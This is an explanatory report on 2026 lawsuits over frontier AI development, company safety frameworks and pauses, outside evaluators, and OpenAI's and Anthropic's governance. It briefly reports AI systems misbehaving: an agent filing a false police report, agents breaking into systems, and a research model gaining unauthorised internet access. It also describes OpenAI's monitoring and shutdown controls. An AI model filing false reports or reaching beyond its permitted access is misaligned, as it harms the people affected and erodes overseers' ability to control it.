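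An organization may be able to sue if it diverted staff time to respond to a company's conduct. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the California Supreme Court let a doctors' group sue an insurer after its staff had spent 200 to 250 hours responding to one of the insurer's policies. An organization must have spent the time on a mission it already had, and the cost of the lawsuit itself doesn't count. Public Citizen, a consumer group founded in 1971, can probably identify work it put aside. The Alliance for Secure AI may find this harder, because a company could argue that responding to AI risks is the group's ordinary work and that it diverted nothing.

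The nonprofits had a good reason to choose a state court. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), the US Supreme Court held that a group can't sue in federal court merely because it spends money opposing the defendant's actions.

### The executives' warnings as evidence

To win an injunction, the nonprofits must show a real threat of future harm, and they quote the defendants as evidence. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* first describes recent incidents, including a false report that an AI agent sent to the Philadelphia police, and then quotes the executives. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2015 that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world." Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.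 In a stock market filing of November 10, 2026, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe caused by AI.

A company can't usually keep its own officers' statements out of court as hearsay, but these statements differ a lot in their value as evidence. Altman made his remark before he helped found OpenAI in December 2015, so it isn't an admission by the company. Amodei's 25 percent covers everything that might go wrong with AI, including what other companies and governments do with it, so it is weak evidence about Claude. The stock market filing is recent and is the company's own statement, but lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of in such documents because investors can sue over one they left out.

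The defense could also quote *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), in which Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and says that with the right choices the risks can be very small.

In 2008 two men filed a similar claim in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider. They feared that the particle accelerator, near Geneva, might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. The Ninth Circuit ended the case, *Sancho v. Department of Energy*, in 2010 because the men had shown no credible threat of harm. The nonprofits are in a stronger position because the people who run AI companies say their own technology could be catastrophic, whereas the physicists who ran the collider insisted it was safe.

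If the nonprofits ask for a preliminary injunction, which would apply until trial, the judge will weigh their chance of winning against the harm each side would suffer in the meantime. Suppose another year of development carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people, and the judge values each life at $10 million. The expected loss is

1/10,000 × 1,000,000 × $10 million = $1 billion.

If the chance is 1 in 100, the expected loss is $100 billion. A freeze that cost $50 billion would seem worthwhile in this case but not in the first, and no expert witness can say with much confidence which probability is closer to the truth. Judges don't usually make this calculation explicitly, but they would face the same uncertainty without it.

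### Could a judge run the freeze?

A company that violates an injunction can be held in contempt of court, so the order has to state clearly what the company may not do. A ban on "new AI models" would be too vague, because a company that retrains an existing model to fix a security flaw might or might not have made a new one. The judge could use the 10^26 FLOP threshold from SB 53, but companies could then keep improving their models in smaller training runs. A ban on recursive self-improvement would be even harder to write, because engineers at these companies already use AI to build the next models, and the judge would have to decide how much of that help to allow.

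The judge could appoint an expert to oversee the companies. Courts have managed complicated institutions this way, though slowly. A federal judge put a receiver in charge of medical care in California's prisons in 2006, and the receivership was still running nearly two decades later. An injunction would also bind only the five defendants, so their competitors in China and any American company not sued could carry on.

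Florida has made a more manageable request in its own suit against OpenAI. In September, its attorney general asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November, according to Bot Mutiny. A judge who granted it would have to check that someone competent was reviewing the models, but would not have to decide which models are too dangerous to build. The order would apply only to OpenAI, but it would be closer to a license requirement than anything in the three state frontier laws.

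### Leaving it to legislators

California courts can decline to apply the Unfair Competition Law when a case would require them to decide complex policy questions. In *Desert Healthcare District v. PacifiCare* (2001), an appeals court refused to decide how a health insurer should share financial risk with the organizations that provided its care. The AI companies can say that California's legislature considered frontier models in 2025 and chose to require disclosure, and that Congress has so far chosen not to act. The nonprofits can reply that courts normally defer to a body that can deal with the problem, and no agency has the power to stop a frontier model. That is a good reply, but a trial judge may still be reluctant to shut down an industry.

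A nonprofit has persuaded federal judges to halt a new technology at least once. In *Foundation on Economic Trends v. Heckler* (1985), an appeals court in Washington upheld an order that stopped the University of California from releasing genetically engineered bacteria on a potato field. A federal statute required the government to assess the environmental effects first, and the judges found that it had not done so properly. They didn't have to decide whether the bacteria were dangerous. Researchers eventually carried out the release in 1987. No federal statute requires a comparable assessment before a company trains a model.

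So a full freeze looks unlikely. The nonprofits might do better to seek a narrow order about agents that break into other people's systems, because they can point to past incidents and a recognizable legal wrong. Surviving the companies' first attempt to end the case could also help them considerably, since they could then demand internal safety records.

Bot Mutiny reported that no defendant had responded by November 13, and the court does not appear to have ruled on anything since. A California defendant normally has 30 days to respond after receiving the papers, so the first responses are probably due in mid-December or later.

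If the judge dismisses the case because the nonprofits lost no money or property, that won't establish that frontier development is lawful or safe. California's attorney general could bring the same claim without having lost anything. If the nonprofits win, they will have shown that these companies' practices broke California law on this evidence, but other developers could still start a training run without anyone's permission.

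### The call to "pace the frontier"

The subscribers' suit began with Amodei's essay of September 12, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that companies must improve AI more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face intrusion. He proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic promised to do regardless of what its competitors did. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and "limits on the rate of unchecked AI progress." Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. He wrote that pacing did not mean halting training, and that some of the coordination in the second step was "legally challenging" and would need government support.

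*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) gives the plaintiffs' account of what happened next. Within about an hour, Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman said he agreed and committed OpenAI to the first step. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the essay the right path forward. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in Northern California. They filed the case, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on behalf of all such subscribers.

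The plaintiffs make a single claim, under Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade." They must prove that the companies made an agreement, that the agreement unreasonably restrained competition, and that it injured them as customers.

### Agreement or agreeing?

One company can't violate Section 1 alone. Anthropic can slow down by itself, and OpenAI can respond by slowing down too. Lawyers call this parallel conduct, and it is legal even if each company expects the others to follow. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can't proceed just by alleging parallel conduct and calling it a conspiracy. The plaintiff must also allege facts that suggest an actual agreement.

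The agreement doesn't have to be secret or in writing. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema manager sent the same letter to eight film distributors, naming all of them as recipients and asking each to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors largely complied, and the Supreme Court found a conspiracy without proof that they had talked to one another. In 2016, a federal judge let passengers sue four airlines that had publicly praised "capacity discipline," meaning fewer seats. The subscribers can argue that Amodei's essay was a similar invitation to act together and that the replies accepted it.

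But the distributors changed their behavior, and it isn't clear what the AI companies agreed to do. Altman accepted the step about evaluators, which doesn't limit how fast OpenAI improves its models, and Musk only expressed an opinion. Amodei's remark about government support also suggests that he didn't think a deal was possible yet.

The allegations about private talks are more promising. The plaintiffs say that executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed a statement in July about the "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow," that a working group had met regularly since then, and that OpenAI's global policy chief confirmed the cooperation on September 15. The plaintiffs have a strong case if the group's notes contain a schedule for training runs, but a weak one if the group only discussed test methods. SpaceXAI does not seem to be part of that allegation, so the claim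 against it rests mainly on Musk's posts.

### Is a slowdown for safety unreasonable?

Courts condemn some agreements between competitors automatically, including agreements to fix prices or limit output. The subscribers say an agreement to slow AI development belongs in that group because it limits the output and quality of AI. The government made a similar claim in 1969, when it accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back pollution controls. The carmakers settled by promising not to make such agreements, and no court decided whether they had broken the law.

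Judges assess most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement substantially harms competition. The defendant must then show a benefit to competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have achieved it. A court would probably apply this rule to shared safety tests and might well apply it to a slowdown tied to safety.

A court may refuse to consider the companies' obvious justification, though, which is that they slowed down because racing is dangerous. Engineers made nearly the same argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). They had banned competitive bidding among themselves because, they said, low bids led to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, since Congress had already decided in favor of competition. The companies would do better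 to argue that customers want models they can trust and that common standards help companies compete to supply them.

The subscribers have a problem with damages as well. Their subscriptions didn't get more expensive. They argue that a customer who pays the same price for a model that improves more slowly has been overcharged. Suppose the slowdown made a $20 subscription worth 5 percent less, or $1 a month. For 10 million subscribers over a year, the loss would be

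10,000,000 × 12 × $1 = $120 million,

which antitrust law triples to $360 million. The 5 percent is the difficult part, because nobody can inspect the models that the companies would otherwise have built. The plaintiffs concede that the alleged agreement is too new to have affected any product on sale, according to Levine. That hurts the claim for damages more than the request for an injunction, which needs only a threatened loss.

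### The argument over a waiver

Competitors may jointly ask the government for a rule that they could not lawfully impose on themselves. The Supreme Court held in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961) that railroads could campaign together for laws that would hurt truckers. But in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), it denied this immunity to makers of steel conduit who had packed a private association's meeting to keep plastic conduit out of its fire safety code, even though many governments routinely adopted the code. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers don't object to the companies' requests for regulation or an exemption.

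Amodei had asked the government to mediate, or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI saw no need to wait for an exemption or legislation before starting work. They may have been thinking of different kinds of cooperation. Companies can share test results or information about attacks with fairly little antitrust risk, but an antitrust lawyer would want a statute before they agreed on how quickly to train models.

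The idea had support in Congress before the essay. *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators had secured a narrow exemption in the bill at one stage of negotiations earlier in the year. The Trump administration has been hostile. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies sought a broad exemption, and officials dismissed the request as "moat-digging," an attempt to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reported that Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, doubted the sincerity of companies that ask for more regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time.

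Critics outside the government are suspicious too. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Whatever its motives, a leader gains if everyone slows down together, which is a good reason to want someone else to set the pace.

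For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts whether an agreement to slow AI development for safety needs special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the agencies. One said industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, as the steel conduit makers did. Another cited the engineers' case and warned that agencies have neither the authority nor the expertise to trade off competition against safety. A third thought regulating AI in advance was the best policy. Only one of those quoted was open to an exemption, and that expert would have accepted guidance instead.

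Several experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a plan. This would help less than they imply, because the letter states only the department's own intentions and subscribers could still sue for triple damages. An informal waiver from an agency would have the same weakness. Congress could protect companies from such suits. The president may already be able to, because Section 708 of the Defense Production Act gives companies a defense against antitrust suits when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved for national defense. Officials who call the companies' request an attempt to keep out competitors are unlikely to use it.

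Guidance is also scarce. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors. They were working on new ones in July 2026, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

### If the subscribers win or lose

The four companies' responses were due in mid-October, and the first case conference is set for December 23 before Magistrate Judge Nathanael Cousins, according to Levine. The court does not appear to have ruled on the claim or certified a class.

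If the companies win because the judge finds they never agreed to slow down, they will still not know whether such an agreement would be legal. They would learn much more from a ruling that a slowdown for safety can pass the rule of reason, but a judge who finds no agreement does not need to decide that. If the subscribers win, the companies will have to stop coordinating, but each could still slow down on its own.

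Both groups of plaintiffs could therefore win, since a company that stops training under a court order has not conspired with anyone. A joint settlement with the nonprofits would be riskier, because if the five companies promised one another to train more slowly, the subscribers could present the settlement as the agreement they have been trying to prove.

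## What do the companies' own safety rules require, and have they been followed?

The only written rules that require a company to stop developing a dangerous model are the ones companies wrote for themselves. SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework, but lets them choose the thresholds.

In its framework, a company usually lists the capabilities that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. It picks tests for each capability and sets a threshold of concern. It then states what it will do if a model crosses the threshold, which may be to add safeguards, withhold the model or stop developing it.

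The tests rarely give a clear answer. Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic had people write plans for acquiring a biological weapon. According to the model's system card, people with only the internet averaged 25 percent, and those who also had the model averaged 63 percent. Even someone with a good plan would be far from having a working weapon, because much of the difficulty lies in laboratory skill. Anthropic decided it could not rule out that the model had crossed the company's threshold, so it released the model with stronger safeguards as a precaution.

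### Biological weapons in three frameworks

The table compares the July 8 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from September 2025.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | The model significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a known type of weapon | The model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | The model helps people with low to medium resources enough to add severe expected harm |
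| Response | Keep protections at least as strong as today's | Strong safeguards against theft, and against misuse before release | Release only after a governance body approves the safety argument |
| Upper threshold | The model can stand in for one of the few hundred specialists who could design a new weapon | The model helps an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or does the whole job without people | None for biology |
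| Response | Extend the same protections to more uses, and propose policies for early detection | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | None |

All three companies have reached the lower threshold or come close enough to act as if they had. Anthropic applied its safeguards to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI applied its own to ChatGPT agent in July. Google reported in August that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the company's early-warning level. Each company still released its model, with extra protection. Anthropic's protections include classifiers (smaller models that screen conversations for dangerous requests), rewards for outsiders who find ways around them, and controls against theft of the model's weights.

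The choice of baseline matters a lot here. OpenAI asks how much a model helps compared with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic's upper threshold uses the AI models of 2023 as an example. If a company instead compared each model with the one before, five models that each helped 20 percent more than the last would multiply the help by

1.2^5 ≈ 2.5,

but none of them would look like a big step.

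OpenAI's written rule is stricter at the upper threshold. The company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that meet its highest standard. But OpenAI also sets that standard, so it can end the halt without any outsider agreeing that the safeguards are good enough.

Anthropic does not promise to stop at its upper threshold. It promises only protections at least as strong as its current ones, applied more widely. But it recommends that the whole industry be able to resist even well-funded attackers, which would probably mean security at about level 4 of 5 on a scale from the think tank RAND.

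### Meta's scenarios and SpaceX's percentages

Meta's Frontier AI Framework, as first published in February 2025, starts from catastrophic scenarios, such as people of moderate skill obtaining a known biological weapon. If a model would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta could not reduce the risk, Meta would stop developing it. If the model gave significant help but did not enable the whole scenario, Meta would not release it. The word "uniquely" weakens the first rule considerably, because even a very dangerous model no longer meets that condition once a competitor's model can do the same thing.

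SpaceX acquired xAI, the maker of Grok, in February 2026. In its Risk Management Framework of August 2025, xAI had set numerical limits. It would deploy a model only if the model answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions, including questions about biological weapons. Outsiders can check a number more easily than a phrase like "meaningful help," but this one looks lax. If every attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would get at least one answer with a probability of

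1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 64 percent.

xAI's limit for loss-of-control risk was a dishonesty rate below 50 percent on MASK, which tests whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true.

### How the promise to pause changed

In its first policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise in May 2025, describing it as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate measures.

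Anthropic dropped that unconditional promise when it rewrote the policy on February 24, 2026. It now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, and says of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace and the careful one would lose its influence.

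This argument depends on how large that influence is. Suppose Anthropic's next model would add 1 percentage point to the risk of a catastrophe, and two less careful rivals would add 3 points each, for a total of 7. If Anthropic stops and its rivals don't change, the total falls to 6. Stopping makes the world less safe only if losing Anthropic's example and research raises the risk from each rival by more than half a point. Nobody has measured this effect, and a company that wants to continue has a motive to overestimate it.

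Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases. If it has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it will delay as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has "strong evidence" that all competitors who will soon have one can make that argument about their own models, it will delay until its safeguards match theirs. Neither promise applies if a careless competitor will soon have a comparable model, though Anthropic says it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases.

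Both promises also cover only "highly capable" models. Anthropic's test for these is whether its models could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost, or whether AI's contribution to research has plausibly doubled the pace of progress. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one, so if effective computing power normally grows ninefold in a year, it would instead grow 81-fold (9 × 9). In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a model that greatly speeds up research does not meet this threshold if overall progress stays level because other sources of progress have slowed.

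Since April 2025, OpenAI's rules have allowed it to relax its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that a rival has released a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk and announce the change, and it must still "keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer." Google DeepMind warned in the February 2025 version of its framework that adopting it might depend on what other companies did.

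OpenAI's rules leave its safeguards unchanged if it can't tell what a rival is doing. Anthropic has not promised to delay in that situation, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether its conditions for delaying apply.

Companies also revise less prominent clauses. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic changed its stronger security standard so that it no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. The company argued that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by ordinary users was more likely. That may be correct, but the timing shows how easily a company can adjust a rule just before it has to comply. Since February 2026 Anthropic has revised its policy four more times, and some of the changes made it stricter, such as a requirement to disclose when it has redacted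 a risk report.

### OpenAI's pauses

OpenAI first restricted a model during the summer because of what it saw in internal use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) says the company had given some staff access to a model trained for long tasks, and paused that access after the model failed in ways the usual tests had missed.

On August 7 OpenAI determined that Astra, a model it was still developing, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in response the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and was still holding back its largest planned run. It had also expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computation as the model activity being monitored.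 Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety.

It is hard to say whether OpenAI kept its rule. Some Astra training and testing continued under tighter security, which does not look like a halt to development. But the rule applies when a model reaches the threshold, and in August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule this out. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the finding on September 1, and by then the company could argue that it had specified the necessary safeguards. OpenAI decided both when Astra reached the threshold and which safeguards were enough, so an outsider would struggle to prove a breach.

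The second pause ran from September 20 to October 1. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI had announced new controls in August to isolate risky work from the internet, so those controls either had a gap or did not yet cover everything.

During that pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring companies to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. The aviation and nuclear industries use similar documents. OpenAI described a full safety case as a goal to work toward.

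By November, OpenAI had made some of this a requirement. Frontier training now has no live internet connection, and the company can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That does not include the time needed to notice a problem. In August, the company aimed to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flagged something. Staff then had another 30 minutes to show that it was a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity.

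OpenAI said in August that it would also revise the Preparedness Framework. The version of April 2025 still appears to be the current one.

### Anthropic's delay

In August, Anthropic did not follow OpenAI. It cited a 186-page risk report and said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that neither company was stopping altogether.

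On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company wanted better security for the weights and better alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. So Anthropic's management chose the delay without a threshold in the framework requiring it, and could presumably have chosen otherwise without breaking the policy.

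Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives a much smaller figure from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Its model suggests that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. Taking 2.5 days out of 42,

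2.5 / 42 ≈ 6 percent

of the delay carries through. The main reason seems to be that research continues while the big run waits, so Anthropic can start in January with better methods. Lifland thinks the model underestimates the effect slightly.

Six weeks may be enough for Anthropic to lose customers and much of its lead over OpenAI, yet make little difference to when somebody builds a dangerous model.

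In its other experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. This could matter more than the training delay, which happens only once, because the wait applies to every new model. Lifland's group estimates that if the wait continued throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The group projects that the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends as a legal requirement would delay the first milestone by about two months and the second by three and a half to five.

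Anthropic has also stopped general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post said the company is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work. The AI Futures Project wants far more and, unlike Amodei, favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible while the United States negotiates a slowdown with China.

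### What embedded evaluators can see and publish

Readers of a company's risk report normally have to trust the company's account of its own models. Embedded evaluators, who are outsiders working inside the company, can check that account.

In its October 2026 post *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, would have access much like that of its employees. Anthropic cannot block their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, but METR, unlike a bank regulator, cannot order the company to change its practices.

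In November, OpenAI described its arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four organizations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, and agreed on a scope of work with each. The organizations publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if OpenAI released the model in the meantime. An assessor who suspects a problem outside the agreed scope may also need OpenAI's permission to investigate it.

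Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX do not appear to have announced anything comparable, although the White House accord encourages it.

Anthropic has a separate procedure for outside reviews of its risk reports. The reviewer sees nearly everything and may publicly criticize both the report and the company's redactions, but may not reveal confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size. Anthropic must hold a review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits information that a safety researcher would consider important. It can therefore publish a heavily redacted report on any weaker model without an outside review, unless its oversight trust asks for one.

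### Did companies keep their earlier promises?

Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* Sixteen companies had accepted eight commitments that the Biden administration first announced in 2023, on matters such as outside testing and the protection of model weights. The researchers turned the commitments into a detailed rubric and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI did best, with 83 percent, and the average was 53 percent. On the security of model weights the average was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero. The other five must therefore have averaged about

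16 × 17 / 5 ≈ 54 percent.

A low score does not prove that a company broke its promise, because a company with excellent security that published nothing about it would also get zero. Secrecy is sometimes sensible in security, but a promise is worth much less to outsiders when they can't check it.

In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray, Campos and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. They assessed what the companies had promised but did not check whether the companies had followed through. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 percent. A company that combined the best practices from all 12 frameworks would have scored 52 percent. One of the most common gaps was the lack of a specific capability threshold for pausing development.

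Companies have missed some simple deadlines as well. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro for public use in March 2025 and published its model card about three weeks later, saying the first release was experimental. In February 2025, xAI said it would finish its draft framework within three months, but it took six.

Anthropic (2026) keeps a public list of its shortcomings under its first policy. One round of tests finished three days late, some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, and one set lacked the planned safety margin. The company judged that none of this had created much risk. It then loosened two of the rules, extending the interval between tests from three months to six because rushed tests can be poor, and dropping the fixed margin because nobody knew how to calculate it reliably. A regulated company would have had to persuade someone else before changing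 a rule it had failed to meet.

### The case for letting companies write the rules

Companies can change their rules much faster than legislatures can change laws. OpenAI described new monitoring and isolation rules four weeks after it disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. Illinois passed its audit requirement in 2026, but the first audits are not due until 2028. Companies also employ the people who understand the newest models, and they can test a model months before an agency would normally see it.

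Amodei adds that good practices spread through competition. When recruits join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the company in the lead, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

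The main objection is that the same company writes the rule, interprets the test result and decides when a pause can end. Karpf doubts that companies racing for customers and investors should police themselves. Lifland expects bitter disputes over any government power to block models, but still prefers such a power to trusting developers to weigh the risks of their own work. Anthropic partly agrees. It writes in its policy that the best way to carry out its industry-wide recommendations is probably for third parties to judge which safety arguments are adequate.

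California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published safety frameworks, but that duty may not cover every safety promise they make. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to address SB 53 and European rules, and said that its Preparedness Framework includes practices beyond what the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance. If a promise to halt development appears only in the voluntary document, a company could argue that breaking it does not violate SB 53. No court appears to have considered that argument.

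## Who can make a company keep its promises?

A safety framework is a public statement, which is not usually a contract. If OpenAI crossed its Critical threshold and continued development, someone who had read its promise to halt would have no claim for breach of contract. California's attorney general can sue over a framework published under SB 53. Whether other promises can be enforced depends on who has standing (the right to bring a claim) and who inside the company can overrule management.

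At most companies, only the directors can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a body that is supposed to put the company's mission ahead of profit. OpenAI has a nonprofit parent, and Anthropic has a trust.

### OpenAI's nonprofit parent

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary, which the nonprofit's directors controlled. On November 17, 2023, the directors fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Employees revolted, investors pressed for his return, and he was back four days later (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI*). Most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later blamed a breakdown in trust, not a dispute over safety.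 The directors had the legal power to fire Altman, but they couldn't run the company without its staff.

OpenAI then proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California were in a position to object. Attorneys general supervise charities because the people a charity serves are usually too many, or too hard to identify, to sue for themselves. Delaware's attorney general represents OpenAI's beneficiaries, who are "all of humanity," according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general supervises charitable assets held in that state.

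Under pressure from both, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in charge. In October 2025 it converted the business into a public benefit corporation (Fortune, 2025), whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the equity, which would not be enough to control an ordinary company. Its control comes from special Class N shares, which give its board the sole power to appoint the corporation's directors and the power to remove them.

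### What the attorneys general obtained

The two attorneys general agreed not to block the conversion if OpenAI accepted their conditions. The *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) between California Attorney General Rob Bonta and OpenAI contains the fullest list. On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, so they must ignore the cost to stockholders. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation may trade safety off against profit.

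The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safeguards, "up to and including halting the release of models," even if a model passes the company's own thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the corporation's board, but he can attend all its meetings and receives everything its directors receive, including safety information.

On paper, the committee can refuse a release. But Stokel-Walker reports that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether a model is safe enough, so a model is released unless the committee intervenes. The memorandum also mentions halting releases but not halting training or internal use, where OpenAI's own problems arose in 2026. The committee could argue that its separate "effective approval right" over safety matters covers those too.

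A bigger weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the corporation's board, so they would be overruling themselves. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, one of the groups now suing for a freeze, called the nonprofit's control "illusory" in an interview about the deal with The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Delaware gave the foundation a year to have at least two directors, including Kolter, who do not sit on the corporation's board. In September 2026 the foundation appointed Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the method of training AI from human feedback. He observes the corporation's board but has no vote.

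If OpenAI breaks the terms, Bonta can take it to San Francisco Superior Court. The foundation must give him 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission for the corporation or weaker rights for the Class N shares. He can't veto these changes, but the notice gives him enough time to ask a judge for an injunction. Customers and employees are not parties to the memorandum and probably can't enforce it.

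The foundation's powers over the corporation last only while it holds the Class N shares, and its own board may give them up. Doing so would probably count as a change of control and require notice. When Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, he relied on public nuisance and unfair competition law rather than the memorandum, which therefore seems untested in court.

### *Musk v. OpenAI*

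Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years. In August 2024 he sued the company, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in federal court. The claims that reached the jury were breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A charitable trust arises when someone gives property for a stated charitable purpose, and whoever holds the property may not use it for anything else. Musk said the founders had taken his donations for a research lab that would benefit humanity and then built a business that enriched them. They denied it. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach.

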